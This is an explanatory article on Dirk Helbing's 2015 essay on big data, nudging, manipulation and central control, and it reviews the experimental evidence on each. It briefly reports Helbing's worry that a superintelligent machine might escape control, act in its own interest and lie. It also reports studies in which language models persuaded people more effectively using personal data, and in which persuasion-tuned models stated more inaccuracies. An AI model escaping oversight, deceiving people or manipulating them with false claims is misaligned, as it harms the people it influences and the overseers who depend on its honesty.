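# Dirk Helbing's 2015 essay "Societal, Economic, Ethical and Legal Challenges of the Digital Revolution"

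## What is the essay, and where did it come from?

*Societal, Economic, Ethical and Legal Challenges of the Digital Revolution* (2015) is an essay by Dirk Helbing, a physicist turned social scientist and professor of computational social science at ETH Zurich. It argues that, after the automation of many production processes and the invention of self-driving cars, "the automation of society is next". Helbing thinks we now face a choice between two kinds of digital society, either of which could use the same information systems. In one, someone at the top decides what people should do and gets them to do it, either by coercion or by what he calls manipulative technologies, which are digital systems that influence people's decisions, often without their noticing. His everyday example is personalised advertising. In the other, people decide freely, take part in common decisions and coordinate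 with one another with the help of computers.

Helbing wants the participatory society for a moral reason and a practical one, which he often doesn't separate. The moral reason is that human dignity, autonomous decisions and democracy deserve defending for their own sake. The practical reason is that he thinks a free society would perform better, and that a society run like a machine would eventually fail by its own standards. The practical claim is more unusual and easier to challenge, since evidence can count against it. He calls himself a strong supporter of the technology, and thinks attempts to stop the digital revolution would fail anyway because every country faces harsh international competition. Five years later, in *The Struggle for Our Future*, he still saw a totalitarian and an empowering version of the digital future, and judged the control-oriented one to be much further developed.

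### From crowds to a simulator of the world

Helbing's *Curriculum Vitae* lists a physics diploma on pedestrian dynamics at Göttingen in 1990, a doctorate on collective social behaviour at Stuttgart in 1992 and further work on traffic modelling in 1996. He became a full professor at Dresden in 2000 and moved to Zurich in 2007. He is best known for the social force model, which treats a pedestrian roughly like a particle in physics, with one force pulling the walker towards a destination and others pushing the walker away from walls and other people. In a simulated corridor, a few hundred of these particles sort themselves into lanes, although the model has no rule for forming lanes.

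Helbing drew a similar lesson from car traffic. When the density on a motorway passes a critical value, small differences in speed grow until the traffic stops, even without an accident. He writes in a footnote to the essay that detailed knowledge of every driver's thoughts and feelings would not have let anyone predict such a "phantom" jam. A coarse model of the overall flow can explain it, and driver-assistance systems that change how neighbouring cars react to each other can help prevent it. This is distributed control, which runs a system through many local decisions instead of one central command. Helbing also worked on self-regulating traffic lights, for which the organisation IDEE-SUISSE gave him an award in 2012.

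Helbing then coordinated FuturICT, a far more ambitious European project. Its core would have been a "Living Earth Simulator", a computing system that used huge amounts of data to model economies, governments, epidemics, agriculture and cultural trends on a global scale. FuturICT competed for the largest research grants the European Union had ever offered. According to CORDIS, the EU's research information service, six pilot projects spent a year refining their proposals, and on 28 January 2013 the European Commission chose two of them, Graphene and Human Brain, to receive one billion euros each over ten years. FuturICT received neither grant. A year later Helbing, quoted in Swissinfo's *Big data sociology, a trend for the future?*, called the project "just a bit ahead of its time". He pointed out that graphene research had won a Nobel Prize and that the brain project had ten years of research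 behind it.

Helbing had wanted to simulate the world before he came to warn against running it from the centre. In June 2014, in *What the digital revolution means for us*, he was still asking for an Apollo-like effort and a "Space Agency for ICT" (information and communication technology). By January 2015 his tone had changed. In *The Self-Organizing Society* (2015), he turned against three imagined devices: a supercomputer that optimises the world in real time, a "Crystal Ball" that predicts the future and a "Magic Wand" that manipulates it. He wrote that a system that collected all the data in the world might well be powerful, but that we had better not build it.

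Part of his reason came from traffic research. Even a supercomputer cannot perfectly optimise a big city's traffic lights in real time, because the computing effort explodes as the system grows, and a society is much more complicated than a traffic system. The other part was the risk of misuse. A single mistake in so powerful a system could do enormous damage, as could a criminal group that gained control of it, and mass data collection had already greatly reduced public trust in companies and governments. Edward Snowden's disclosures about the US National Security Agency, which began in June 2013, between the lost bid and the essay, probably pushed Helbing in the same direction, since his footnotes mention the agency more than once.

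Helbing concedes in the same text that he would perhaps agree to a "wise king" who ruled with big data if it really could find the best decisions for everyone, which a civil libertarian would not say. His objection starts from the judgment that such rule cannot work, though he also defends freedom.

FuturICT had a participatory side from the start, so I don't think Helbing turned against its simulator out of resentment at failing to get it funded. In 2012, before the funding decision, he and his colleagues were already using the
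phrases "participatory computing" and "road towards ethical ICT" in the titles of their publications about the project. The emphasis later shifted from the simulator to citizen participation, and in the essay's conclusion FuturICT stands for a "largely distributed, decentralized approach" to a digital society.

### Publication and form

Helbing posted a preprint of the essay in April 2015, and Jusletter IT, a Swiss online journal on law and information technology, published it on 21 May. Springer reprinted it in 2019 as a chapter of *Towards Digital Enlightenment*, a volume Helbing edited, where he gives the May date as that of first publication. Some paragraphs come from an article he wrote in 2014 for *Die Volkswirtschaft*, a Swiss magazine on economic policy, under a German title describing big data as the magic wand and raw material of the 21st century. Parts of the essay therefore describe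 the world as it looked a year before publication.

The essay has four parts. The first surveys technology trends in big data, then machine learning and superintelligence, then persuasive technologies and nudging. In the second, "Attempt of a Technology Assessment", Helbing considers what could go wrong with each of these, and in the third he makes recommendations for each. The last part presents his conclusions and returns to the choice from the opening: "What society would you choose?" He then lists what he takes to be the lessons of FuturICT and ends with a call to build participatory information systems together.

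The essay presents an argument and reports no new data or experiments. Its 89 footnotes cite some papers in *Science* or the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, quite a few of them Helbing's own, along with many newspaper reports and a video of two phones talking to each other through Apple's Siri assistant. Helbing also reprints a notice from the Zurich police fining him 40 francs because a camera had measured his car at 54 km/h, or 51 after the safety margin, one more than the limit. He adds that he wasn't the driver. He uses the notice to argue that big data would let the authorities find and punish every small lapse, while a society needs room for mistakes in order to learn. The notice is a good illustration but no more than that, and the same is true of a fair number of the news items.

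### The terms the argument depends on

Helbing describes big data by four features, usually called the four Vs. Volume means that the files and the number of records are huge. Velocity means that the analysis often has to happen in real time, and variety means that the data are heterogeneous and unstructured. Veracity, despite its name, refers to the problem that the data are probably incomplete and unrepresentative, and contain errors. Much of the essay's scepticism comes from this problem, because collecting more unrepresentative data does not make the data representative.

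Helbing uses "machine learning" to mean algorithms that find patterns by themselves, whereas older programs only look for patterns that somebody has specified. Deep learning, which appears in the subtitle, is machine learning that uses neural networks with many layers. In 2008 Chris Anderson, then editor of *Wired*, had announced "the end of theory", claiming that enough data would make the scientific method obsolete. Helbing calls this an almost religious belief. He proposes testing it by giving universal learning algorithms the raw data of experimental physics, without human knowledge to guide them, and seeing whether they discover the laws of nature. His main technical worry is overfitting, in which a model is so flexible that it fits the random variation in past data and then predicts badly.

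Nudging comes from the economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, whose book *Nudge* popularised the idea. A nudge steers people's choices by changing how options are presented, without forbidding any of them. For example, a canteen might put fruit at eye level and cake further back, but still within reach. Helbing treats nudging as manipulation from the outset. He uses the word for a state's use of digital devices to manipulate decisions, towards healthier or greener behaviour or even a certain election result. Thaler and Sunstein would dispute this, since they insist that a nudge must be easy to avoid. Helbing worries about nudges that people never notice. Later in 2015, he and eight co-authors criticised data-driven nudging, which they called "big nudging", in their Digital Manifesto, known in English as Scientific American's *Will Democracy Survive Big Data and Artificial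 Intelligence?*

Helbing contrasts this with informational self-determination, a person's control over who uses which of their data, and for what purpose. The legal term comes from the census judgment (*Volkszählungsurteil*) of 15 December 1983, in which West Germany's Federal Constitutional Court ruled on citizens' constitutional complaints against a census planned for that year. The court derived the right from the constitution's protection of human dignity and the free development of the personality. It reasoned that people who cannot tell what others know about them will try not to stand out. Someone who expects the authorities to record attendance at a meeting may stay at home, and so give up a basic right without anyone forbidding its use. The court held that this harms the common good as well as the individual, because a democracy depends on citizens who are able to act and take part.

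Despite this right, the state may collect personal data when an overriding public interest requires it, but only under a clear statute and only to a proportionate extent. The judges upheld the census itself but struck down provisions for passing on the data, including one that let local authorities use the answers to correct their population registers.

Helbing fairly summarises the judgment in one sentence, as finding that continuous and uncontrolled recording of behaviour damages personal and societal development. He then adds his own argument that societies need innovation to cope with change, that innovation needs people who dare to experiment, and that people who feel watched will not do so. He gives the example of porcelain, which came out of failed attempts to make gold. He also applies the principle to companies as much as to governments, whereas the 1983 case concerned the state.

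The wisdom of crowds is the tendency of many independent judgments, taken together, to be more accurate than most single ones. Helbing regards it as the basis of both democratic decisions and financial markets, and he is strict about its conditions: people must be sufficiently well educated, gather and judge their information separately, and decide independently. A little statistics shows why independence matters so much. Suppose that $n$ people guess a number, that their guesses are right on average, that each error has variance $\sigma^2$, and that any two errors have correlation $\rho$. The error of the average guess then has variance

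$$\sigma^2\left(\frac{1}{n}+\frac{n-1}{n}\,\rho\right).$$

With a thousand independent guessers, $\rho$ is zero and the typical error shrinks to about a thirtieth of one person's. If the correlation rises to just 0.1, perhaps because everybody has read the same feed, the typical error stays at about a third of one person's, however many more people join in. In 2011 Helbing published a paper with Lorenz, Rauhut and Schweitzer on how social influence can undermine the effect. That loss of accuracy is why he counts mass manipulation as a danger to the quality of decisions as well as to freedom.

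Superintelligence means a machine that surpasses human intelligence. Helbing thought in 2015 that such machines were only a matter of time, and wondered whether some already existed. He cites the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book on the subject and public warnings from Elon Musk and Bill Gates, though he says he thinks more positively about artificial intelligence. He argues that two identical superintelligent machines in different places would take in different information, build up different learning histories and sometimes come to different conclusions, so their answers may be opinions rather than facts. He also worries that such a machine might escape control, act in its own interest, lie, or catch a computer virus and develop something like a "brain disease".

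Helbing worries more about who would use the machine. People who strive for power, including criminals and extremists, will want such a powerful tool, and even well-meaning governments may be tempted to shape a whole society with it. He would rather invest in collective intelligence, in which many people and tools contribute different knowledge to a problem and no single person or tool makes the final decision.

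## Can personal data be used to steer what people do?

*Societal, Economic, Ethical and Legal Challenges of the Digital Revolution* describes manipulation in five steps. Companies record what people click on, buy and search for. They use these records to build a profile of how each person thinks and feels, then predict what the person will do next. They fit an advertisement or a nudge to the person's known biases, and the person acts on it without knowing why, in a state Helbing compares to hypnosis. The evidence is good for the first two steps and weaker for the other three, though Helbing writes about all five with much the same confidence.

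### From clicks to predictions

Helbing says that 3,000 to 5,000 personal records exist for more or less every person in the industrialised world. He gives no source, and the number means little without a definition of a record, but the scale is believable. In *Networks Of Control*, Christl and Spiekermann quote Oracle telling marketers in 2015 that its data included more than 10 billion purchases, itemised by product, from 1,500 retailers, and over 3 billion records of donations by US households. Oracle was advertising, so it had reason to overstate these figures.

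Helbing could have supported his claims about profiling better. He writes that clicks reveal which party a person is likely to vote for, but cites no source. Kosinski, Stillwell and Graepel had already tested something close to this in *Private traits and attributes are predictable from digital records of human behavior* (2013), using the Facebook Likes of 58,000 volunteers. Given one Democrat and one Republican, their model correctly identified which was which in 85% of pairs. Helbing does cite a paper for his next claim, that people's Google searches reveal what they will do, including their financial trades. But that paper, by Preis, Moat and Stanley, compares stock prices with the total volume of searches in Google Trends, which doesn't reveal what any one searcher is about to buy.

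Helbing says that predictions of individual behaviour seem to work in more than 90% of cases. He mentions the companies Recorded Future and Palantir, but doesn't say which behaviour they predicted or who checked the predictions, so the figure is hard to interpret. For example, in a group of 1,000 people, of whom 20 will buy a car this month, a program that correctly classifies 90% of the buyers and 90% of the others would flag 18 buyers and 98 people who won't buy. Only about 16% of the people it flagged would buy a car. A program that predicted "no car" for everybody would be right 98% of the time but wouldn't identify any buyers.

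A car dealer would still pay for the list, since the people on it are nearly eight times as likely to buy as people picked at random. Targeted advertising can therefore be profitable even when the advertiser is wrong about most of the people it targets. Such advertising is far from creating the clockwork society that, according to Helbing, some strategists hope for.

The publisher of *Towards Digital Enlightenment*, the 2019 volume that reprints the essay, goes further in its description of the book, claiming that profiles can predict our behaviour better than our friends, families or even partners can. The claim probably comes from *Computer-based personality judgments are more accurate than those made by humans* (Youyou, Kosinski and Stillwell, 2015), in which a computer and people's friends rated their personalities. The computer's ratings, based on Likes, correlated at 0.56 with people's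 own questionnaire answers, against 0.49 for a friend's ratings. But a correlation of 0.56 leaves about two thirds of the variation unexplained, and the main test was predicting a questionnaire score rather than behaviour.

Even a perfect forecast would not be enough for the last two steps. To steer people, a company has to know who would act differently after seeing a message. Someone who is already certain to vote, for example, can't be made more likely to vote. The company can only learn who would act differently by showing the message to some people and not to others.

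### The experiments on Facebook and OkCupid

In a footnote, Helbing cites news reports about experiments of this kind by Facebook and the dating site OkCupid. For one week in January 2012, Facebook altered the News Feed, the stream of friends' posts, of 689,003 randomly chosen users. Kramer, Guillory and Hancock explain in *Experimental evidence of massive-scale emotional contagion through social networks* (2014) that the software hid some posts containing positive words from one group and some containing negative words from another. Each such post had a 10% to 90% chance of being hidden on a given viewing. Two control groups had a similar share of posts hidden at random. Software then counted the emotional words in the users' own posts.

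Users who saw fewer positive posts used fewer positive words, by 0.1% of all the words they wrote, and more negative ones, by 0.04%. Hiding negative posts had the opposite effect. Kramer and colleagues report effect sizes between 0.001 and 0.02 in Cohen's d, which expresses the difference between two groups in standard deviations. Psychologists usually call 0.2 small. Users wrote roughly 180 words each that week, so a 0.1% drop amounts to one fewer positive word every five or six weeks. The researchers measured word use and inferred a change in mood from it.

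The secrecy of Facebook's study caused more trouble than the effect it found. In *Editorial Expression of Concern and Correction*, Verma, the journal's editor-in-chief, wrote that Facebook might not have fully respected the principles of obtaining informed consent and letting people opt out, although as a private company it was not obliged to follow the federal rules. Helbing is right that people didn't notice, but Facebook did not use people's profiles to decide what to hide, so the study cannot support his claim about tailored influence.

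*A 61-million-person experiment in social influence and political mobilization* (Bond, Fariss and colleagues, 2012) describes a Facebook experiment that changed behaviour outside the site. On the day of the US congressional elections in November 2010, about 60 million users saw a reminder to vote, along with the faces of up to six friends who had clicked a button to say they had voted. About 600,000 users saw the reminder without the faces, and another 600,000 saw no reminder. The researchers checked several million of these users against public voting records. Turnout was 0.39 percentage points higher among those who saw the faces than among those who saw no reminder, while the reminder alone made no measurable difference. The researchers estimated that the message produced 60,000 extra votes directly and another 280,000 as its influence spread among friends, though the second estimate depends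 much more on their modelling.

OkCupid ran a cruder test, which its co-founder Christian Rudder described in a 2014 blog post, *We Experiment On Human Beings!* The site normally shows each pair of users a percentage for how well they match. For some pairs with a true score of 30%, it displayed 90%. This raised the chance that a first message would lead to a conversation of at least four messages from 10% to 17%. That is a big effect for this field, and OkCupid got it by lying to people about something they had asked it to tell them, which requires no detailed knowledge of their biases.

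Kramer and colleagues argued that even their smallest effect mattered, because across all of Facebook it would have meant hundreds of thousands of emotional expressions a day. The arithmetic is fair, but a large total doesn't mean that any one person has lost control of their decisions, and its importance for society depends on whom it affects and where. The 340,000 extra votes in Bond's experiment were about 0.14% of the voting-age population, and the reminder went to supporters of both parties. In 2000, though, a margin of 537 votes in Florida decided the US presidency. The legal scholar Jonathan Zittrain pointed out in 2014 that Facebook could show such a reminder only to the supporters of one party, which seems a more realistic danger than hypnosis. Personal data would then matter a great deal because Facebook would use it to choose the recipients, even though they would all see the same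 harmless message.

On hypnosis, Helbing says, again without a source, that personalised advertising uses subliminal messages. The idea became famous in 1957, when the market researcher James Vicary said he had flashed "Eat popcorn" onto a cinema screen in New Jersey for three milliseconds at a time. He later admitted that he had too little data to draw any conclusions. According to Scientific American's *How Advertisements Manipulate Behavior*, later research found that subliminal messages can have some influence, but only under certain circumstances.

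### What influence does to a crowd

Helbing's second worry is that influence makes people's judgments less independent, and so leads crowds to make damaging mistakes. His evidence is an experiment he helped to design, which Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues (2011) report in *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect*. They put 144 students at ETH Zurich into groups of twelve and asked them six factual questions, such as how many murders Switzerland had registered in 2006. Each student answered each question five times and earned money for answers close to the truth. Between rounds, the students saw their group's average answer for two of the questions, everyone's answers for another two, and no answers for the remaining two.

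The true number of murders was 198. The average first guess was 838, because a few students guessed far too high, so the researchers took logarithms to tame the extreme answers, which brought the group's estimate to 174. They then used an identity that holds for any set of guesses $x_1,\dots,x_n$ with average $\bar{x}$ and true value $\theta$:

$$(\theta-\bar{x})^2=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(\theta-x_i)^2-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(x_i-\bar{x})^2.$$

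In words, the group's squared error equals the average squared error of its members minus the diversity of their guesses.

When students saw the others' answers, diversity fell sharply, but the group's error did not rise. A footnote reports that it fell slightly, though partly by luck, because most guesses were too low and the average was too high, so showing people the average moved their guesses up towards the truth. By the identity, if diversity falls and the group's error does not rise, the average individual error must fall. Social influence therefore made the students' own answers better on average, which is hard to reconcile with the essay.

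The students' guesses bunched together so tightly that the truth often ended up near the edge of their range or outside it, and the students became more confident even though the group had learned nothing. As Lorenz and colleagues point out, a government that consulted such a group would find its advisers in agreement and could easily trust them too much. False certainty is a real harm, but the essay's claim about more mistakes is stronger than the experiment allows.

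Later work limits the claim further. In one task in *Modelling Influence and Opinion Evolution in Online Collective Behaviour*, people in groups of six guessed proportions, and their median error fell from 11.9 to 9.8 on a scale of 100 after they had seen the others' guesses twice. In *The Network Dynamics of Social Influence in the Wisdom of Crowds*, Becker, Brackbill and Centola (2017) randomly assigned people to a network where everyone had the same number of contacts, a network with one person at the centre, or a control group. In the network with equal contacts, influence made the group's average more accurate because the people furthest from the truth tended to change their answers most. In a centralised network, the group can be only as accurate as the people at its centre, as Becker (2018) explains in his dissertation, *The Network Dynamics Of Social Influence In The Wisdom Of Crowds*.

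That result supports Helbing more than it undermines him, since a platform that reaches everyone is about as central as an influence can be. But equal networks don't always do better. Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues (2022), in *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence*, reanalysed four experiments with 2,885 participants, including the one from Zurich. When a few first guesses were far too high, groups did better if some members had more say than others. A plain average includes every extreme guess, whereas a randomly chosen leader is unlikely to have made one. They found no structure that was best for every question.

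None of these experiments included a manipulator. The participants saw honest guesses from people who also wanted to be right. Suppose a company pushes everybody's guess in the same direction by an amount $b$. The average then moves by $b$ too, however many people take part. If the company has an interest in the answer, the crowd will probably do worse. This arithmetic makes Helbing's fear reasonable, but the Zurich experiment adds little support for it.

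### Nudges, targeted messages and chatbots

Much better evidence on how strongly nudges affect behavior has appeared since 2015. DellaVigna and Linos (2022), in *RCTs to Scale*, obtained the full records of two large US "nudge units", teams that test nudges for governments. Across 126 trials with 23 million people, nudges raised the share who did the desired thing by an average of 1.4 percentage points, compared with 8.7 points in trials published in academic journals. DellaVigna and Linos attribute about 70% of the gap to selective publication, meaning that trials with striking results are more likely to appear in journals.

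The same problem caused a dispute that year. Mertens, Herberz and colleagues pooled more than 200 studies in *The effectiveness of nudging* and found an average effect of 0.43 (Cohen's d). Maier, Bartoš and colleagues replied with *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias*. They corrected the same data for missing studies and got 0.04, with a plausible range from zero to 0.14. Their title slightly overstates the result because, as they acknowledged, an average over very different techniques can hide some that work. The nudge units' records are the better guide because they include the failures, and they point to a small but real effect. A gain of 1.4 points would be useful to a tax office but would disappoint anyone who hoped to run a society this way.

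But few of those nudges used detailed profiles, so they don't test what Helbing and his co-authors later called big nudging. Matz, Kosinski and colleagues came closer in *Psychological targeting as an effective approach to digital mass persuasion* (2017), matching Facebook advertisements to personalities inferred from users' Likes. Matched advertisements led to up to 50% more purchases than mismatched ones. In the beauty campaign behind that figure, the advertisements reached about 3.1 million people, of whom 390 bought something. Critics noted that Facebook's software selects which users see an advertisement, so the groups may have differed from the start.

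Findings in politics are similar. In *Quantifying the potential persuasive returns to political microtargeting* (2023), Tappin, Wittenberg and colleagues found that choosing the best message for each kind of person could be at least 70% more persuasive than sending everyone the same message. But this advantage appeared mainly for one of the two policies they tested, and using more than one fact about a person didn't increase it. If this is right, thousands of records about a person are little more useful for this purpose than one well-chosen record.

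Language models can now write a separate message for every reader at almost no cost. Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025), in *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, had 900 people debate online against either a human or GPT-4. Some opponents received a few facts about the person they were debating, such as age, education and political affiliation. When GPT-4 had these facts, the odds that the person moved towards its side were 81% higher than with a human opponent who had none (margin of error 26% to 161%). Without the facts, GPT-4 did about as well as the humans, who gained no clear benefit from having them. This is the best single result supporting Helbing's argument that personal profiles can be used to tailor influence.

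*The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (2025), a much larger study by Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, found by contrast that personalisation added less than one percentage point of attitude change. The study tested 19 models on nearly 77,000 people in the United Kingdom, across 707 political issues. Additional training for persuasion made models up to 51% more persuasive, and better instructions made them up to 27% more persuasive. The most persuasive models made the most factual claims in a conversation, and also tended to get more of their facts wrong.

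The second study is more reliable because it is larger. Its results suggest that AI's persuasive power comes mostly from the arguments and from how developers train the model, and that personal data adds a modest amount. But the researchers gave their models a fairly thin description of each person. A company that holds years of someone's private conversations with a chatbot has much more to work with, and we can't tell from these experiments what it could do with them.

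### When is influence manipulation?

Even if personal data did make influence much stronger, it would still be an open question whether that influence was manipulation, as Helbing assumes. Defenders of nudging reply that people keep all their options. The usual example, which also appears in *The Philosophic Turn for AI Agents* (2025), is an employer who enrols staff in a pension plan by default and lets them opt out. Madrian and Shea (2001) found that this raised participation among new employees at one American company from about half to 86%. This is one of the largest effects in the literature, and it did not require personal data.

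Defenders also argue that no presentation is neutral. The employer has to either enrol people in the plan or leave them out until they say otherwise, just as the canteen has to put something at eye level. If some influence is unavoidable, they say, it may as well be helpful. This is a good reply to anyone who objects to defaults as such, but it works less well for personalised messages, because an employer can lay out a form without building a profile of anyone's weaknesses.

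*Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* makes Helbing's worry about unnoticed influence more precise by defining online manipulation as covert influence that targets and exploits weaknesses in how a person decides. On this view, the deeper harm is to the person's autonomy, even if they lose no money. The definition distinguishes the earlier cases fairly well. Bond's voting reminder was open, although the experiment around it was secret. OkCupid's false scores were covert and exploited people's trust. Facebook's filtering of moods was also covert, but it's harder to say which weakness it exploited. The pension default exploits people's inertia, but it need not be covert, because the employer can announce it to everyone.

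Telling people they are being nudged may not weaken the nudge much. Loewenstein, Bryce and colleagues (2015), in *Warning: You are about to be nudged*, told people that a form about end-of-life care had a default and what the default was meant to do, and it still affected their choices. Defaults can therefore work without secrecy, so a nudger can't justify hiding one by saying that it wouldn't work otherwise. The finding also weakens any definition of manipulation that relies on secrecy alone, since people may still be influenced after a warning.

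Personalisation makes nudging harder for people to detect and challenge, a problem that the usual defence of nudging doesn't address. If a canteen manager puts the most profitable dish at eye level, all the customers pass the same counter, so they can see the arrangement, discuss it and complain. If the manager could show each customer a different counter, based on that customer's habits, nobody could tell from their own counter how the manager was trying to influence the others.

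## Why does the essay oppose concentrated data and central control?

In *Societal, Economic, Ethical and Legal Challenges of the Digital Revolution*, Helbing objects to mass data collection first because he thinks people who lose control of their data also lose control of their lives. One of his examples is credit, where the terms of a loan might depend on the behaviour of people the borrower has never met. He writes that some banks have cancelled loans because the borrower's neighbours fell behind with their payments, but his only source is a German web page on "geoscoring", the practice of rating people's creditworthiness by where they live.

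In a better-documented American case, American Express cut the credit limit of Kevin Johnson, an Atlanta businessman, from $10,800 to $3,800 in 2008. The company wrote to him that other customers who had used their cards where he shopped had a poor record of repayment. This is very close to what Helbing fears, but it also exposes a gap in his argument. Control over his own data would not have protected Johnson, because the company judged him by other customers' repayment records.

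Helbing also warns that algorithms can disadvantage women, disabled people and minorities without anyone noticing. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (2019), Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues describe an example, a program that American hospitals used to choose patients for extra care. The program had no information about race, but it used the expected cost of treatment as a stand-in for illness, and the health system spends less on Black patients than on equally sick white ones. Correcting this would have raised the share of Black patients chosen for extra care from 18% to 47% of the total.

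Helbing also worries that data will expose every small offence, and he uses his speeding fine as an example. If the authorities then punished only some offenders, justice would become arbitrary. He thinks the presumption of innocence would also be lost, since it assumes that most citizens are good and only a few are guilty. He cites the huge number of prisoners in the United States as a warning, but that number began to climb in the 1970s, long before big data.

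Much better evidence came later from Australia, where in 2016 the government began comparing welfare records with tax data in a scheme known as Robodebt. The software, which did not use artificial intelligence, averaged each person's yearly income across the year. This created false debts for people with irregular work, and the government left it to them to prove that they owed nothing. In 2020 it agreed to refund 470,000 debts.

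People can lose control of their data and still control their own lives. A shop that uses someone's purchases to choose an advertisement does that person little harm. Serious harm came when an organisation used data to decide something important and the person could not easily contest the decision or go elsewhere. Johnson could go elsewhere by applying for another card, but welfare recipients had no other government to apply to.

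Data collection might also restrict people before anyone decides anything about them, as the German judges argued in the census case. Jonathon Penney tested this in *Chilling Effects* (2016) by counting views of 48 Wikipedia articles on terrorism-related subjects, such as al-Qaeda and car bombs, before and after Snowden's disclosures in June 2013. Views fell by a fifth or more, and a rising trend became a falling one. News events also affect what people read, so the study can't prove that fear caused the whole drop, but the timing is hard to explain without it. Penney measured only reading, so Helbing's further claim that people who feel watched invent less remains a guess.

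### The wise king

Helbing also worries about what the holders of all this data might do with it. He uses the term "wise king" for a ruler who collects everything there is to know, works out the best policy and imposes it on everybody. A superintelligent machine could work out this policy for the ruler.

Helbing distinguishes two forms of central control. "Big Brother" is a dictatorship that relies on surveillance. "Big Manipulator" shapes people's opinions and decisions, so that they do what the ruler wants and may believe it was their own idea. Helbing thinks manipulative technologies are probably the most dangerous he discusses, because people can't resist them if they don't notice them. Experiments on nudges and targeted messages suggest that Big Manipulator would be much weaker than he assumes, at least with the methods tested so far.

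Helbing accepts that someone could probably run a society by surveillance, manipulation and coercion, but expects that it "would not work well and not for long". One reason is that nobody knows the right goal function, the measure an optimising system is set to maximise. A bad choice may take years to show. The hospital program, for example, predicted costs well, but cost was the wrong thing to predict.

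Helbing therefore recommends that different places pursue different goals, much as an investor holds a varied portfolio. Suppose that any goal has a 10% chance of being disastrous. If ten countries share one goal, there is a 10% chance that all of them suffer. If each chooses independently, the average number that suffer is still one, but the chance that all ten do is one in ten billion. Diversity helps because a country whose goal proves disastrous can get help from its neighbours and copy their policies.

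### Can anyone predict a crowd?

Helbing opposes concentrated data and central control partly because, he argues, a ruler could predict 96% of individual decisions correctly and still be wrong about society. The figure comes from laboratory experiments that Mäs and Helbing later published in full in *Random Deviations Improve Micro–Macro Predictions* (2020).

In the first study, groups of 20 people sat at computers that linked them in a ring, each with four neighbours. In each of 150 rounds, everybody chose red or blue. Players earned one unit for every neighbour who picked the same colour, plus a bonus for picking their own favourite colour, which the researchers had assigned as red for half the group and blue for the other half. The players learned only what their neighbours had chosen in the previous round.

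The researchers checked how often players chose the colour that would pay best if their neighbours repeated their last choice. Across both studies, 96% of decisions followed this rule. With a bonus of one unit, the two colours should have coexisted forever under this rule, because two of each player's neighbours shared the player's favourite. Sticking to it would pay three units, and switching only two. But if two nearby players deviate, the player next to them has three neighbours of the other colour and gains by switching, which leads the next player to switch, and so on round the ring. In all three groups with this bonus, everyone soon settled on one colour. With a bonus of three units, deviations didn't spread, and the colours coexisted to the end.

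An older example makes the point even more sharply. Granovetter (1978), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*, imagines 100 people in a square, each of whom will join a riot once a certain number of others have joined. The thresholds run from 0 to 99. Let $N(k)$ be the number of people whose threshold is $k$ or lower. If $k_t$ people are rioting now, the number rioting at the next step is

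$$k_{t+1}=N(k_t).$$

The person with threshold 0 breaks a window, which brings in the person with threshold 1, then the person with threshold 2, until all 100 are rioting. If someone with threshold 2 takes the place of the person with threshold 1, the riot stops at one person, because nobody else will join a single rioter. A forecaster who knew 99 thresholds exactly and was off by one on the other would predict 100 rioters when there would be only one.

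This is only an illustration, and real crowds may be less sensitive to small differences. Macy and Evtushenko (2020), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II*, simulated crowds whose thresholds varied around an average of 25. Under Granovetter's strict rule, about a quarter of the crowds drew in nearly everybody and the others stalled. When people also made occasional mistakes, at an average rate of 3%, practically every crowd of 100 was fully involved within 25 steps, because somebody always joined too early and filled the gap in thresholds. Groups of ten stayed unpredictable, and where a crowd started with too few instigators, mistakes could make the outcome harder to predict. But because a society is so large, its members' mistakes may sometimes make its behavior easier to forecast.

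Mäs and Helbing had a similar result. When they added random deviations to their rule, it correctly predicted when the group would and wouldn't agree, though not on which colour. In a second study, they rearranged the ring so that all of a player's neighbours had the opposite favourite. With the smaller bonus, both versions of the rule predicted that players would keep swapping colours in step, but the players saw what was happening and quickly settled on one colour. The 96% figure is therefore a good reason not to assume that accurate predictions about individuals produce accurate predictions about the group. But it describes how well people followed a rule in a game designed to make them follow it, and a better theory partly solved the problem without any personal data.

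Helbing concludes that a ruler could not control an unstable society even if he foresaw events, because one failure sets off others faster than he can respond. This is plausible if the ruler acts late, but someone who knew every threshold in Granovetter's square could prevent the riot by keeping one person at home. Helbing's example is therefore a reason to fear Big Manipulator as well as to doubt his competence, because detailed personal data would show him which small interventions could have large effects in an unstable society.

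### Calculation and diversity

Even a ruler with the right goal and good forecasts would still have to calculate the best policy, which Helbing thinks is hopeless. His standard example is traffic lights. With 100 junctions and two settings for each, there are $2^{100}$ combinations at any moment, or about $10^{30}$. Nobody knows a fast method that always finds the best one. He adds that the world's complexity grows faster than computing power, so a central planner falls further behind every year.

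This argument rules out a perfect king but not a fairly good one. Delivery companies face equally hard problems when planning routes, and they settle for plans that are good enough. Local control doesn't find the perfect answer either. Helbing makes a stronger argument in *The Self-Organizing Society*, which is that a central authority usually can't collect and process everything that local people know. The economist Friedrich Hayek used much the same argument against central planning in 1945. Helbing concedes that a central system could imitate a decentralised one, but he expects it to cost more and to miss some of the information that matters.

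Helbing's last reason is that central rule makes people alike. He argues that ambitious rulers would see minorities as "unnecessary complexity" and put pressure on them, although new ideas always start with a minority. He compares society to an ecosystem, which may collapse when it loses too many species, and calls the social equivalent a "diversity collapse". He also cites a map of scientific influence as evidence that fundamental innovation happens mainly in free, democratic countries. But most of those countries are also rich, so a map can't separate the effect of freedom from that of well-funded universities.

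### Do the lessons of traffic apply to societies?

Helbing's best evidence that local control can work comes from traffic, which is an unusually favourable case. Nearly all drivers want to arrive quickly and safely, so few would dispute the engineer's goal, but people disagree about what a tax system or a school is for. A decentralised society still faces the problem of choosing a goal, because somebody has to write the rules under which people coordinate. Helbing acknowledges that self-organisation can produce financial crashes and crowd disasters. His remedy is to change the rules and make people pay for the harm they do to others, but it's hard to see how that could be enforced without some central authority.

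Decentralised control isn't always better for traffic, either. Air traffic controllers tell airline pilots when to land and how high to fly, and the system has an excellent safety record.

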